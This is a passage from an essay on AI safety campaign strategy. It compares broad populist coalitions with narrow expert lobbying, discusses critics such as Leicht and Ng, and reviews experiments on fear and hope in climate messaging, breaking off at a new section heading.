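The essay is less convincing when it compares a London march of about 300 people in February 2026, which it treats as a protest about extinction, with a small-town petition in Pennsylvania that gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data center. Signing a petition takes far less time than marching. Real Media's *Pull the Plug* also describes the march as a joint event by PauseAI and Pull the Plug, and one of the issues was how social media and AI affect young people. So the marchers had turned out for a fairly broad set of complaints.

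In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from spring 2026, Alex McCoy, who works on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, explains the strategy by calling jobs, surveillance, children and data centers the "symptoms" that bring people out to protest. The disease, in his view, is a small group of unaccountable investors and executives gathering enormous power, and he thinks people who fear extinction see the same disease from another angle. He doubted that talk of extinction would bring hundreds of people to a protest, though PauseAI's London march in November suggests he was too pessimistic.

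John Sherman, a former television producer who runs a nonprofit called GuardRail Now, says extinction is his main concern but that campaigners "have to take side roads to get to the destination". He describes an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI rules at work, and a company is building a data center behind the neighbourhood school. One child is always on ChatGPT, and another wants to leave college for a construction job. Sherman wants campaigners to take up all of these worries.

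A smaller worry about AI can lead people to the larger risk only if it helps them understand that risk. A parent who asks why a chatbot said something terrible to a child may learn that its makers can't fully control what it says, and can then see why a much more capable system would be dangerous. The essay on extinction risk makes this argument, which works well for chatbots but less well for data centers, since many people oppose those only because of their electricity bills.

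Climate campaigners made a similar move. For years they relied on graphs of temperature and carbon dioxide, and later they talked more about asthma from traffic fumes, energy bills and jobs building wind turbines. Transformer says that linking immediate harms such as traffic pollution to long-term risk helped make a global problem tangible. The biggest American climate law is called the Inflation Reduction Act, a name that doesn't mention climate. Campaigners also had some luck, because burning petrol causes both the fumes and the warming, so one law can reduce both.

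Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, has made the fullest case for a mass movement on AI. Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025), in *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?*, found a small movement split between people working on present harms and people worried about extinction. In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025), the lab named five things that decide whether a movement takes off: a shared grievance, a triggering event, leaders with a story to tell, money and networks, and a political system open to change. It judged at the time that grievances about AI were scattered and that most people enjoyed their chatbots too much to be angry.

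That was in June 2025. The OpenAI incident of July 2026 and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic may since have begun to provide two of the missing ingredients, an event and a spokesman. The article credits the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Detroit man whom a facial recognition system misidentified, with forcing cities such as San Francisco to ban the technology, but San Francisco banned it in 2019, the year before the arrest.

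Cathy Rogers, one of the lab's researchers, thinks climate groups succeeded because they pursued a shared goal in different ways. They disagree about a great deal, but they all want to slow and reverse global warming. Some try to change how the public talks, with phrases such as "climate emergency". Others buy shares in energy companies to press for change from inside, or work to elect green candidates. Hollywood writers, people who live near data centers and researchers who write about superintelligence share no such goal.

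*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes organizing around opposition to concentrated power and urges safety people to talk to unions and churches. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, makes a related argument in the institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*. She says that work on government policy will fail without power built from below, and that people need to see AI as something that affects their material lives.

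Some people whom safety advocates hope to recruit don't want to join them. In *The siren song of AI safety*, Chen advises those who care about AI's real-world harms to resist the safety banner, because he thinks it leads to a bureaucracy of audits that never questions how companies collect data. Allies may also expect safety groups to break with the labs. Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) lists Anthropic, which many safety people regard as the best of the big developers, among the companies with defense deals and concludes that there is "no clean option". Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* quotes Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Bernie Sanders, accusing safety groups of "coziness around AI development". A safety group that wants these allies may have to give up some of the access the narrow campaign depends on.

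Advocates of breadth also have a legal precedent. Molly Russell, a British teenager, died after Instagram's algorithm had shown her harmful material, and her father's campaign turned a story about one child into an argument about how companies design their products. The Online Safety Act that followed gave a regulator duties that ministers can extend. After a scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, the British government said it would tighten the act to cover AI chatbots, according to The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026). This is evidence that a law about a present harm can grow, but the essay on extinction risk itself says that extending such a law to frontier models is the least proven part of its case.

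### The case for a narrow campaign

The policy writer Anton Leicht expects a mass movement to end up controlled by the wrong people. He made his main argument in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025). Like McCoy, he starts from the fact that complicated arguments about loss of control won't draw large crowds to protests. A movement therefore has to recruit people who are worried about jobs, the environment or big technology companies, and speak to them in very simple terms.

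Fixed demands hold movements together, and members often feel betrayed when leaders change them. But AI safety advocates have to keep changing their demands as the technology changes. A movement that had organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around rules for models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, would now be defending an unworkable demand.

It would also be unable to show progress. Road safety campaigners could count deaths and use the count to decide when to move on from seatbelts to car design or speed limits. Nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction in the same way. Leicht concludes that leaders who can't point to victories will lose control of the movement, and that its members will drift towards demands that are easier to understand, such as punishing big companies.

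The data center moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026 is the closest thing to a test. Leicht predicted in *Press Play To Continue*, published days later, that safety advocates would lose out in a coalition like this because nearly every other group in it has a bigger lobby. Legislators might pass a pause but drop the export ban, or slow the release of models but let companies keep developing them internally. He expected politicians facing an election to take the quick domestic win and put off the international treaty the whole plan depends on.

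Transformer agreed with much of this and called safety "a very junior partner" in the anti-AI coalition. Sanders spoke about extinction at length when he announced the bill, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs. The bill does not define "safe" or "effective".

But *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* points out that the bill banned the export of advanced chips to countries without laws against existential risk, the kind of clause Leicht expected to disappear. This doesn't refute Leicht, because legislators trade clauses away when a bill is close to passing, and this one never was. Transformer still wrote that drawing on populist support might be the only way to get extinction considered at all.

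Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved to AI safety in 2021, told Transformer that passionate people with a really bad understanding of the situation would overwhelm a wide alliance. He said the two sides struggle to agree about data centers' water use. Many local opponents believe that data centers will drain their water, and many people in AI safety think that fear is exaggerated. A safety group that doubts the claim can't honestly repeat it, and disputing it would annoy its new allies in the middle of their campaign. The group could keep quiet, but a group that relies on its technical expertise for influence can't do that very often.

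Leicht also fears for the support AI safety already has. In July 2025, 99 senators voted to strip a ban on state AI laws from a bill. He thinks this happened because politicians believed the public anger was genuine. If wealthy donors had paid to organise that anger, supporters of the ban could have called it fake, and officials would have discounted the real anger too.

Reputations can also suffer. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him to run its public engagement, when clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the labs down. He said he regretted the remark. Many people know AI safety only from the news, so a comment like that can colour their view of every researcher in the field.

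Leicht's *Seductive Salience* (April 2026) extends the argument to public attention. He argues that once voters care strongly about AI, policy follows their general mood. He expects that if unemployment rises for any reason, people will blame AI and legislators will act on the blame. He accepts this for issues such as redistribution, where nothing will happen without public pressure, and says that broad coalitions are good at blocking things. But he thinks rules for frontier models need a precision that won't survive a popular campaign, so he would keep them out of public attention for as long as possible.

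This position is awkward in a democracy, and Leicht admits that it keeps him up at night. He answers that elected representatives have some right to try a solution first and let the public judge the result. McCoy calls this "anti-politics", arguing that Congress will pass something on AI anyway and that the organised groups that turn up will shape it. Leicht's answer also depends on more than one side being represented in private policy talks. He thinks it is, because AI policy groups are now well funded and reasonable officials are listening.

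The narrow approach has produced results. Britain's AI Security Institute hired experienced people from the leading labs to test models, and other countries set up similar institutes. Inside the labs, safety researchers won large shares of computing power for work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. A three-person team at ControlAI persuaded over a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to publicly back AI safety measures. It did so by talking about extinction, so a campaign aimed at a narrow audience can still be very blunt.

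Much of the insiders' work was fragile, as the fate of Biden's executive order showed, and critics say the labs' safety teams make the AI race look respectable. Transformer quotes Daniel Filan of METR, which evaluates AI models, as saying the record might look odd from outside. If people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, he said, you might suspect something was going wrong.

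The last worry is that a mass movement would become tied to one party. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht argued in August 2025 that Republicans would find it hard to turn against AI because they were in government while it spread and needed the donors and voters that the technology industry had brought them. A movement that talks mostly about lost jobs may therefore win more support from Democrats than from Republicans, whatever its organisers intend. By early 2026, The Contentious Politics of AI Network described the Democrats as increasingly the party against data centers, although Republicans have also won primaries on the issue. *The current AI strategic landscape*, by a veteran of campaigns on climate and economic equality, describes a left-right split as disastrous and almost inevitable.

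Leicht supports some kinds of public organising. He admires Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against AI-made images of child sexual abuse, and he would like to see similar groups for artists and workers. The wide alliance would include much the same groups, but Leicht wants them to stay separate, with nobody trying to lead them all towards extinction risk.

### One bill, two campaigns

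Suppose a legislature is considering a bill on the strongest AI models. The bill would require outside experts to test each model before a company uses it, even internally, to see whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape its developer's control. The company would then have to fix any problems they find.

In a narrow campaign, researchers would take the bill to a few legislators and national security officials, and try to win over some of the labs. Testing firms would probably support it because it would bring them business, and they would want protection from lawsuits. The labs would want to keep their secrets and to face one national rule instead of fifty state ones. They would also want a say in what counts as passing. The drafters would probably find this easiest to concede, because few people outside the negotiations would notice.

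Illinois enacted something like the result in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. It became the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way and the first to require a yearly outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York's version called for only one audit, when a developer first became large enough for the law to apply (Capitol News Illinois, 2026). The Illinois bill passed with broad support from both parties.

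OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the law, Springfield Business Journal reported, but TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would make highly subjective judgements without national standards. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and the audit rules follow later (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Leicht's own plan for AI policy puts independent assessment second, after basic transparency, so the law is close to what he wanted.

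*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that each company writes its own framework for managing catastrophic risks, including a model escaping its developer's control, and that auditors check whether the company has followed it. The audits are weak because a company that promises little can pass. It must publish its modest promises, which may embarrass it, but publishing them does not let outsiders test the model and order repairs.

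A wide campaign for the same bill would start with parents' groups, unions, artists and people who live near data centers. Parents would want experts to test how chatbots treat children. Unions might ask for a study of job losses before a company sells a new system, and artists might ask for a list of the works used to train it. People near data centers would want protection from higher electricity prices. The bill would gain many more supporters and opponents, since each demand would lead another industry to oppose it.

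When the bargaining started, the companies would look for something to concede. Tests for child safety are fairly easy to accept and popular with voters. Tests on models that a company uses only inside its laboratory would intrude on its most secret work, and few voters have thought about them. If the sponsors had to drop one rule to pass the bill before an election, they would probably drop that one, and most of the coalition would still celebrate. Safety advocates could refuse to support the weaker bill, but the bill would lose the backing of only a few experts and hardly any votes.

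The wide campaign might still do better in the long run. A new government can quietly repeal a technical rule that only specialists understand, but parents would protest loudly if it repealed a law they regard as their own. Anyone choosing between the two strategies is partly guessing whether allies are more likely to trade the rule away at the start than opponents are to repeal it later.

The narrow campaign also benefits from the wide one. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht advises both sides to use the threat of populism to force an early compromise. The companies will find that threat credible only if someone is organising the populists.

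### The charge of manipulation

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and one of the best-known teachers of AI, objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter to his readers from spring 2026, he says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. As evidence for his objection, he describes a large British study that tested alarming messages and found that extinction largely failed, while AI warfare and environmental damage did better. He expects a flood of warnings on those two subjects to follow.

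Ng thinks this has done harm before. He blames oil companies for spreading fear of nuclear power, which he says led to millions of early deaths caused by air pollution from the fuels used instead. He also says data centers do much less environmental harm than the public believes. He accuses big AI companies of exaggerating danger to block free models that compete with theirs.

He doesn't name the British group, but some of this fits Social Change Lab. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the group promised to find three to five concerns and framings that would make people more willing to act. The candidates included job losses, warfare, surveillance and existential risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025), based on work for the Seismic Foundation, similarly argues for leading with harms close to home.

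One reply is that choosing among true messages isn't lying. A doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking may talk about his grandchildren instead of his arteries, because she knows which he cares about. This defence works only if she believes both messages. Advocates who privately think that data centers use a trivial amount of water, and campaign on water use anyway, are doing what Ng describes. Sherman was open with a journalist about his side roads, but he should also tell the parents he recruits.

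An alliance can reduce the problem by letting its members speak for themselves. Nurses who complain about AI in hospitals aren't pretending to care about hospitals in order to stop superintelligence, and they don't need a safety group to tell them what to say. *The current AI strategic landscape* takes this view. It supports a movement that engages everyone but argues that people should work on what they honestly believe in.

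Advocates can also point out that everyone in politics tests messages. Leicht advises the AI industry to develop, test and poll a message on job losses that friendly politicians can repeat without looking foolish. This shows that the practice is ordinary, but not that it is right. Ng's test, which seems fair to both sides, is whether an organisation's position is consistent and persuasive or whether it is promoting whatever will sway the public at that moment. An advocacy group could pass by publishing its full list of concerns in order of importance and sticking to it when the polls change.

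### One demand, many reasons

PauseAI US has tried to gain the numbers of a wide alliance without drifting from its goals. Felix De Simone, its organising director, told Transformer that the group welcomes people who worry about AI for any reason, if they agree with its proposed solutions, above all a pause in the race to artificial general intelligence. A teacher worried about cheating and an engineer worried about extinction would therefore sign up to the same demand, whereas in most coalitions each new group adds its own.

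This answers a good part of the capture argument. Leicht himself says that the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union did very well because it united all kinds of people around a single policy, and that AI safety has no goal on that scale. But a pause is such a goal. His objection to it, in *Press Play To Continue*, is that a pause in America alone would push the work into other countries, and that a treaty binding everyone would take years. That is an objection to the policy itself, and it would apply just as much if ten experts were proposing a pause in private.

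British voters who agreed on leaving the EU disagreed about what leaving meant, and their politicians fought over it for years. People who agree on an AI pause could divide in the same way. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to building data centers, while protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 wanted each AI company's head to commit to pausing if all the others did.

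The membership rule excludes people who want audits or stricter liability but think a pause is a mistake, including many AI safety researchers. It also doesn't suit people who oppose a data center in their own county but would accept one in the next. Elmore has said that the group's protests are often very small because people who truly understand the issue tend not to like protesting.

De Simone also insists on messages that work for both parties. He wants to avoid "at all costs" what happened to climate change in the United States. But the group can't choose who takes up the cause in Congress, where the best-known supporters of a pause so far are on the left, although the Republican senator Josh Hawley has expressed sympathy. Many voters will never see the group's leaflets and will take their party cue from the politicians.

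### Dilution and polarization

Both sides make testable predictions. If a wide alliance dilutes the main aim, bills backed by one should lose their clauses on catastrophic risk between first draft and final law more often than other bills do. Too few AI bills have passed to make that comparison yet, but climate campaigners have worked with allies on laws for decades, and their record could be used instead. To test the hope that present harms lead people to care about the larger risk, researchers would have to follow people who joined a campaign over a data center or a chatbot, and ask them a year later whether they had started to worry about losing control of AI.

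Researchers could test whether a broad alliance causes polarization by measuring the gap in opinion between the parties' supporters before and after one forms, and comparing any change with the change on a similar issue that nobody organised around.

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that exposed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to competing political narratives about AI and automation and let them sign real online petitions. The narratives moved people's policy views in the expected directions, but they also made people less willing to take political action and reduced support for the more extreme petitions, so polarization fell.

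Neither side would have predicted that. Leicht expects political attention to produce something wild, and McCoy expects a political story about power to move people to act. But the narratives were about jobs and the economy, and people saw them only once, in a survey, while a party can repeat its message for years.

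## What climate experiments found about fear and hope

The idea that fear makes people withdraw came from research on health campaigns, before climate advocates argued over it. Psychologists have tested frightening messages about disease on volunteers since at least the early 1960s. Climate researchers borrowed the main theory from them and later ran their own experiments, which have grown from a few dozen people to tens of thousands.

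### Why fear is supposed to need a remedy

The communication researcher Kim Witte built the extended parallel process model to explain why some frightening messages work and others fail. Witte first published it in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). Witte's *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995) illustrates it with skin cancer. A man who hears a warning about the disease first judges how bad it is and how likely he is to get it. If the threat doesn't seem to concern him, he considers the message no further. Witte thinks this happened with radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 American officials said that 80 million households should test for it. The test was cheap and simple, but the public barely responded, because people assumed their own homes were fine.

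If the threat does worry him, he then asks whether sunscreen works and whether he could use it properly. If he thinks so, he buys some to reduce the danger, which Witte calls danger control. If he thinks sunscreen is useless, or that it's too late for him, he tries to reduce his fear instead. He may avoid the subject, tell himself that the risk is exaggerated, or decide that someone is trying to manipulate him. Witte calls this fear control, and found in earlier research that people who do more of it do less about the danger.

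So a more frightening warning makes people respond more strongly, and their confidence in the remedy determines which way they respond. Witte calls the point where fear overtakes confidence the critical point. Someone who is sure that sunscreen works never reaches it, so stronger warnings only make him more careful. Someone who thinks nothing works reaches it immediately. A moderately confident person takes more care as the warnings get stronger, until the danger seems too big and he gives up. If Witte is right, alarm can help one reader and harm another, and Mann and Wallace-Wells may each have been right about some readers.

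The model fits personal precautions such as wearing sunscreen better than it fits politics. Nobody can pass a carbon tax alone, so a voter also needs collective efficacy, the belief that people can succeed by acting together, which the original model doesn't treat separately. Witte also counts angry protests by a nuclear reactor's neighbours as fear control, alongside denial and ignoring the reactor, though someone campaigning to close the reactor would call those protests a success.

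### The early evidence that fear backfires

Climate communicators got the idea that fear backfires mostly from two papers. In one, "Fear Won't Do It" (2009), Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole asked people in England how they felt about various pictures of climate change. The frightening ones got attention and made the problem seem important, but also left people feeling they could do nothing about it. Research like this is good at finding out how people talk about a picture, but it can't show that people who saw a frightening picture went on to do less than people who didn't.

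In 2011 the American social scientists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer reported that dire messages could reduce belief in global warming. They thought this happened because many people believe the world is basically just, and a future in which children suffer for other people's pollution contradicts that belief, so some readers doubt the warning instead. The effect appeared among people who believed strongly in a just world, but not when the text ended with solutions. The experiments were small, with 97 students in one and 45 volunteers in the other.

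Health researchers later pooled much more evidence and mostly found the opposite. Pacific Standard's *Boo! Now, Do What I Say* describes a 2015 meta-analysis, which combined the results of 127 papers with more than 27,000 participants. Dolores Albarracín, who co-wrote it, said that fear appeals change attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and that there are "no identifiable circumstances under which they backfire". A 2013 meta-analysis is closer to Witte. It found that threat had a limited effect when people felt able to act, but it pooled just six studies. University of Waterloo's *5c. Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns*, a course page that compares the two meta-analyses, calls the evidence mixed. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they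 don't work.

Whether fear seems to work also depends on what researchers measure. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved people's attitudes to vaccines and their intention to get vaccinated. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the fear appeal made no difference.

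### Eleven messages in 63 countries

The largest climate experiment measured both what people said and something they did. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), which Willer co-authored, reports a megastudy, a single experiment that tests many messages on the same outcomes so that researchers can compare them. The researchers randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to read one of 11 messages or, as a control, a passage from Dickens's *Great Expectations*.

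One of the 11 was pure doom framing. It warned that people who worry about polar bears and rising seas are "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". The text closely follows the opening of Wallace-Wells's article "The Uninhabitable Earth", so the megastudy came close to testing the piece that Mann and his co-authors had attacked in 2017.

The researchers measured four things:

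- belief, from four statements such as "Climate change is a global emergency", which people rated from 0 to 100;
- support for nine policies, including carbon taxes and public transport, on the same scale;
- willingness to share a climate fact on social media, yes or no;
- effort, in a dull task that planted real trees.

The doom message raised the share of social media users who were willing to post a tip about diet by 12.1 percentage points, more than any other message did. The tip was that giving up meat and dairy at two out of three meals could cut emissions from food by 60 percent, which it described as an easy way to fight climate change. People were therefore agreeing to share a remedy rather than the warning. The researchers recorded only what people said they would do.

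The same message did little or nothing for average belief or policy support. Other messages did slightly better. Belief rose most, by 2.3 points, after people read about two recent disasters in their own region and wrote about how such events would affect their families. This exercise is gloomy and close to present-harms framing. Policy support rose most, by 2.6 points, when people wrote a letter for a small child to read in 2055, describing what they had done to protect the planet. A hopeful message about successful campaigns, including the one that saved the ozone layer, also raised policy support. The best messages for belief and policy support were not consistently gloomy or hopeful.

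Average belief in the sample was already 85.7 out of 100, so it had little room to rise. Among people with low to moderate belief, from 0 to about 65, the doom message appeared to reduce support for climate policy. This is the best modern evidence that fear backfires, but it supports a much narrower claim than the old advice. The researchers had to estimate people's initial belief from answers they gave after reading the message, so the result for this group is less certain than the overall averages. They didn't ask about belief in a just world, so they didn't test Feinberg and Willer's explanation.

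Doom messages made even sceptics more willing to share posts. This is a problem for campaigners, because a frightening campaign could prompt its supporters to post, and if they repeat the warning, they may make their doubtful friends less willing to support the policy.

To plant a tree, participants had to search a page of 60 numbers and mark each one with an even first digit and an odd second digit. They could do up to eight pages. No message increased the number of trees, and at least four seemed to lower it, including the doom message and the letter to a child. The researchers considered whether bad news had made people feel that planting trees was futile, as Mann and Stoknes would expect. But the messages that did worst also took the longest, and people may have run out of patience. After the researchers adjusted for time, five messages had a positive effect, but the doom message did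 not. In the control group, 53 percent of people completed all eight pages, so no message could have increased their total.

The study's online tool shows results for any country or group, but campaigners should use it carefully. For example, telling people that 99 percent of expert climate scientists agree about climate change raised policy support by 9 percent in Romania and lowered it by 5 percent in Canada. But Romania had 411 participants split into 12 groups, about 34 in each, and differences that large can easily appear by chance. Still, expert judgment can't replace testing. In a linked study, neither academics nor members of the public predicted the effects on tree planting better than simple rules, such as assuming that nothing would work.

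Calling climate change a crisis, a milder kind of alarm, had no effect of its own in another large experiment. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) compared two messages among 10,527 people. One said that 97 percent of scientists agree humans are changing the climate, and the other added that 88 percent call it a crisis. Both corrected people's idea of what scientists think and made them slightly more likely to believe in climate change, but neither directly raised support for public action.

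### Hope that gives people something to do

*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) measured political action, which is more relevant than tree planting to a campaign that wants new laws. The researchers randomly assigned 31,324 Americans to one of 17 messages or, as a control, to a five-minute video about tying knots. Afterwards people could sign up to a climate group's newsletter, sign a petition, write to their representative or give some of a $10 bonus to an environmental organisation. The researchers delivered the letters and paid out the donations of 100 people chosen at random.

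They combined these actions, along with several promises, into scores from 0 to 100. The table shows which message did best on each.

| Outcome | Most effective message | Gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Raising awareness: newsletters, sharing a video, promising to talk about climate or march | Collective efficacy and emotional benefits | 10 points |
| Political action: petition, letter, promising to support climate candidates | Collective efficacy and emotional benefits | 6 points |
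| Financial action: donating, promising to leave a bank that funds fossil fuels | Keeping American nature pure | 6 points |
| Personal habits: promising to fly less and eat less red meat | Correcting mistaken ideas about what climate change costs households | 6 points |
| Letter to a representative, taken separately | Protecting nature as a patriotic duty | Odds 27 percent higher, or roughly 47 people in 100 instead of 41 |
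| Donation, taken separately | Keeping American nature pure | 7 points, or about 70 cents of the $10 |

The collective efficacy message and the purity message did well on several outcomes, but the exact ranking isn't reliable because the top message on each of the four combined scores was not clearly better than the runner-up. The collective efficacy message described successful climate campaigns, said that taking part would make people happier and connect them with others, and asked them to write about such experiences. In follow-up experiments, combining the evidence of success with the emotional part worked better than using either alone.

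The message's example of success was the Sunrise Movement's role in winning the Inflation Reduction Act. Congress has since cut back that law, so a campaigner using the message today would have to explain why.

People may also have acted because the message mentioned the actions that the survey then offered them. For example, telling people that contacting officials works, then inviting them to contact one, strongly hints that they should do it. The researchers recommend testing this separately.

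The megastudy also tested a message that combined fear with solutions, drawing on 2011 work by Feinberg and Willer, who were both co-authors of the megastudy. The message described rising seas, droughts and heat waves, stressed how unfair it was that children and the poor would suffer most, and offered ways to respond. It did less well than the message that combined efficacy with good feelings. This is some evidence against the idea that a frightening message becomes effective once it includes a plan. It isn't a direct test, however, because the American study didn't test the same warning without the solutions, and the 63-country study didn't test the doom text with solutions added. Neither megastudy therefore made the comparison that would settle the argument between Hoel and the hope camp.

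A message about the extra benefits of climate action, such as jobs, cleaner air and cheaper energy, did no better than the knot video on any score, and neither did one that stressed America's responsibility for past emissions. Such arguments are popular with Stoknes and many campaigners and may still help recruit allies or get a bill through Congress, but they didn't persuade individual readers to act.

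The purity message was the main success among Republicans, and most other messages had little effect on them. It described national monuments as sacred and pollution as tainting the land. Republicans who read it scored 7 points higher on financial action, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 11 because only about 360 Republicans saw each message. The purity message builds on another of Feinberg and Willer's ideas. It is a mournful message about losing something precious, while the other of the study's two strongest messages was upbeat.

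Goldwert and colleagues also tested a bipartisan cue, in which people read about a White House ceremony where Joe Biden and Kamala Harris celebrated a bill with the Republican senators Mitch McConnell and Rob Portman. They don't list it among the best messages for any outcome or for Republicans. This is weak evidence against party cues in general, because voters have heard climate messages from their own party's leaders for years, and one paragraph about two senators is unlikely to change much.

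### What people are hopeful about

The American result seems to clash with earlier research on hope. *Hopium or empowering hope?* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023) combined 46 studies of hope and climate engagement, which included acting, intending to act, supporting policies and seeking information. In the studies that measured how hopeful people were, the correlation between hope and engagement was 0.18.

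A correlation of 0.18 is weak on a scale from -1 to 1, where 0 means two things are unrelated. If a crowd were split into a more hopeful half and a less hopeful half, about 56 of every 100 people in the more hopeful half would be more engaged than average, compared with 44 of every 100 in the other half. The correlation also doesn't show that hope makes people act. Someone who spends a Saturday planting hedges with neighbours may feel hopeful because of it. All the purely correlational studies measured hope and engagement at the same time, so they can't show which came first.

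The average hides large differences in the correlation, depending on what people were hopeful about. For hope about climate change in general, it was only 0.13. For hope about actions people could take themselves or with others, it was 0.40, which would make the split about 63 to 37. When people were hopeful because they thought climate change wasn't a serious problem, it was -0.40, so the more hopeful were less engaged. This last group looks a lot like Ritchie's complacent optimists. A survey that asks only "Are you hopeful about the climate?" lumps them together with people who are hopeful about taking action.

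Experiments are better evidence of cause because researchers decide who reads the hopeful message. Across 33 attempts to raise hope, engagement rose by 0.08 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another, and with a gain this small, about 97 percent of the two groups' scores would overlap. The messages did make people more hopeful, but once the researchers left out one unusual study, the messages that raised hope most didn't raise engagement most. Whatever makes a message work may also raise hope, without hope being the cause of the engagement.

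Geiger and colleagues found no general sign that raising hope reduces engagement, which is mildly reassuring for campaigners who worry that hope breeds complacency. The exception was a small set of messages saying that action would keep conditions as they are, which did worse than messages about losses. The researchers point out that these studies had no neutral comparison group, so the warnings about losses may have increased engagement rather than the other messages reducing it.

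The most common kind of hopeful message told people that society can solve the problem, for example with solar panels or new policies. Across twelve attempts, these messages had an average effect of 0.05, which is close to zero. The collective efficacy message in the American megastudy had an effect of 0.30 on awareness. One likely reason for the difference is that the older messages described solutions without suggesting that readers might take part, while the newer one was about people who had organised and won. A hopeful article about cheap solar power may well please its readers without leading them to act.

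### Fear, dread and the policies people support

Different feelings also seem to go with different policies. *Emotional signatures of climate policy support* (Myers, Roser-Renouf and Leiserowitz, 2024) found that fear was most closely linked with support for regulation, such as stricter emissions standards, and hope with support for government investment in clean energy. Guilt and anger went with support for policies that cost people money. These are correlations, and news about emissions may more easily frighten people who already want strict rules. But if the pattern holds for AI, fear would suit AI safety campaigners better than hope, because they mostly want regulation.

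Fear may also need to be distinguished from similar feelings, such as dread. In Britain, 418 participants in the 63-country project rated how strongly they felt each of ten emotions at that moment, without reference to the climate. A 2026 analysis found that support for climate policies was higher among people who felt more fear and lower among those who felt more dread. The researchers suggested that dread is a more intense fear, which would fit Witte's critical point. None of the ten emotions clearly predicted belief in climate change, and together they didn't predict how many trees people planted.

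The evidence for this result is thin, though it will appeal to anyone who wants to reconcile Wallace-Wells with Mann. The researchers tested ten emotions against three outcomes, and with 30 tests, one or two results will usually look significant by luck. Fear and dread also overlap heavily, and a statistical model that includes both can easily give them opposite signs. All ten emotions and gender together explained only about 5 percent of the differences in policy support. The emotions may not have caused those differences, since people rated their emotions after answering the policy questions. Nobody has yet tested the distinction by showing people one text that produces fear and another that produces dread.

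### What a few points mean for a million people

Suppose a climate group pays to put a message in front of a million adults. If the message raises the share of them who would sign a petition by 2 percentage points, the group gets 20,000 more signatures. If it raises the share by 10 points, it gets 100,000. Many people who hear about these experiments will picture this, and for sharing on social media they'd be right. A gain of 12.1 points would mean about 121,000 more people willing to post, if all million use social media. (A third of the participants in the 63-country study didn't.)

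This picture is wrong for the other results, because their points are not shares of people. The 63-country study measured policy support as the average of answers on a scale from 0 to 100. A gain of 2 points could mean that all million people raised their answers by 2, in which case perhaps nobody would vote differently. It could also mean that 20,000 people went from total opposition to total support and the other 980,000 didn't change. A campaign would much prefer the second, but both give the same average.

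The 10-point gain in the American study has the same problem. The awareness score averaged four measures, so a gain of 10 points equals four tenths of an action per person, or 400,000 actions across the million. But two of the four measures were ratings of how firmly people promised to talk about climate change or go to a march, so some of those 400,000 actions would only be people moving from "maybe" to "probably". Goldwert and colleagues found that 65 percent of the control group, who had watched a video about knots, were likely to commit to attending a march, though no climate march has drawn close to 65 percent of a country's adults.

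Inattention would reduce the numbers further. People in these studies had agreed to take a survey, and most spent several minutes on the message. Vlasceanu and colleagues also excluded about 24,000 of the 84,000 people who finished, because they failed an attention check or didn't complete the practice task correctly. Hardly anyone reads an advertisement that carefully. If one person in a hundred did, the campaign would effectively reach 10,000 people, and gains of 2 and 10 points in a yes-or-no share would amount to 200 and 1,000 people. One in a hundred is only a guess to make the arithmetic easy, but any realistic figure would cut the gains a lot.

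Both megastudies also showed each person one message, once, with no opposing message. In the American study, a quarter of the participants answered another survey two weeks later, and the researchers could detect no remaining effect, though the sample was too small to rule one out. In a real campaign, an oil company can respond with its own advertisement, and a politician can call climate change a hoax. A rival message could cancel a 2-point gain, or it could provoke people into caring more.

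A group with a limited budget could instead spend much more time with far fewer people. Geiger and colleagues found two studies of longer experiences, such as a training programme or a computer simulation of climate policy, with an average effect of 0.49, about six times the average for attempts to raise hope. Two studies are not much to base a budget on, and two of the experiments in the meta-analysis, apparently these ones, had no control group and only compared people with themselves beforehand. Still, an afternoon with 2,000 people might do more for a campaign than a few seconds with a million, and testing this would be fairly cheap.

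## What tests of AI warnings have found

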